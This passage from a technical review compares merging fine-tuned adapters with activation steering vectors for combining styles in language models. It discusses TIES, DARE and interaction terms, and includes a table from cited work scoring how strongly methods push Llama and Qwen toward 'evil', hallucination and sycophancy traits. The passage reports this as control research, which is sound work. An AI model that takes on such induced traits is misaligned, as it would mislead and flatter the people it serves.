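| Adapters, with TIES | 60.9% |
| Adapters, with DARE and TIES | 77.8% |
| Adapters, with trained interaction terms | 79.9% |
| Mean-difference vectors | 27.4% |
| Steering vectors derived from the adapters | 42.6% |
| The same, with trained interaction terms | 46.4% |

Merging did far better than steering, but the comparison is uneven because the merged adapters changed every layer, while the steering vectors acted at only one. The averages also mix single styles with pairs and triples, so they don't show how often all three styles appeared together. In Radevski and colleagues' stricter test, merged adapters did much worse with three requirements than with two.

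To derive a steering vector from an adapter, Kunda and colleagues calculate how an activation starts to change as the adapter's strength rises from zero, then average this over many prompts. Applying these vectors at every layer makes the comparison with adapters fairer. On Qwen, the vectors reached 76.4%, compared with 89.4% for the added adapters. The gap was much larger on Mistral (32.6% against 76.7%) and Gemma (33.7% against 68.5%). A constant vector doesn't capture how an adapter's effect varies with the prompt and with the adapter's strength, which seems to lower performance substantially on Mistral and Gemma.

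TIES had improved merging for separate tasks, but it clearly hurt here. Trimming weakens every adapter, and choosing one sign discards one style's changes in favor of another's, even though the reply needs both. Combining DARE with TIES avoided most of the damage, probably because dropping 90% of the changes leaves little for TIES to trim and few places where the adapters conflict.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, provide a more even comparison, though only for single traits. For each method, they report the highest trait score, out of 100, that left coherence at 70 or above:

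| Model and trait | Steering vector | Steering vector converted to weights | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 14 | 63 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 62 | 99 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 64 | 95 | 90 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, evil | 9 | 62 | 74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hallucination | 89 | 100 | 74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, sycophancy | 90 | 90 | 60 |

Task vectors outperformed ordinary steering on all three traits for Llama, but ordinary steering did better on two of the three for Qwen. Contrastive weight steering, another method that requires fine-tuning, scored between 66 and 100. Changing weights is therefore often stronger than ordinary steering, but the advantage depends on the model and the trait.

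The middle column shows what happens when the steering direction stays the same but the push depends on the input. Perin and colleagues multiply the unit steering vector u by a row of numbers r calculated from the existing weights, so the change to the layer's output is

ΔW·x = (r·x)·u

This edit has the same form as the trained linear gates of Hsu and colleagues, with r·x as the coefficient, but needs no training. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses a similar edit that steers more strongly when a component's output already points in the steering direction. With Perin and colleagues' conversion, adding two edits that use the same r is the same as converting the sum of their steering vectors, so vectors that cancelled before conversion still cancel, though in practice r differs somewhat between traits.

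### Which remedies carry over

TIES is a poor fit for steering vectors because its result depends on the choice of coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but their second entries have opposite signs, so TIES discards that entry and returns (1, 0). Rotating both vectors by 45° gives (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), and TIES keeps both in full. The individual entries of the residual stream need not have separate meanings, so opposite signs in one entry may not mean that the vectors conflict.

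DARE has a different drawback. Dropping 90% of a steering vector's entries and rescaling the rest preserves the average push along the original direction, but adds noise that makes the vector about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long. A longer total shift is more likely to damage the generated text.

Linearised fine-tuning has no direct equivalent for extracted vectors, but Azizi and colleagues' removal of sharply curved components pursues the same goal.

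The most promising idea to borrow may be Kunda and colleagues' interaction terms. For each pair of adapters, they train an extra weight change whose strength is the product of the two coefficients, so it disappears when either style is off. This gained only 1.7 points over plain addition of the adapters, which is within the uncertainty, but steering has more room to improve. The steering version would be

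h' = h + a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + a₁·a₂·v₁₂

where v₁₂ is the part of the joint direction that the separate vectors miss. It requires only four group averages and no training. If v₁ and v₂ come from the same four groups of examples, setting both coefficients to 1 adds exactly the difference between the averages for both and neither. Ten attributes would need 45 of these extra vectors for their pairs.
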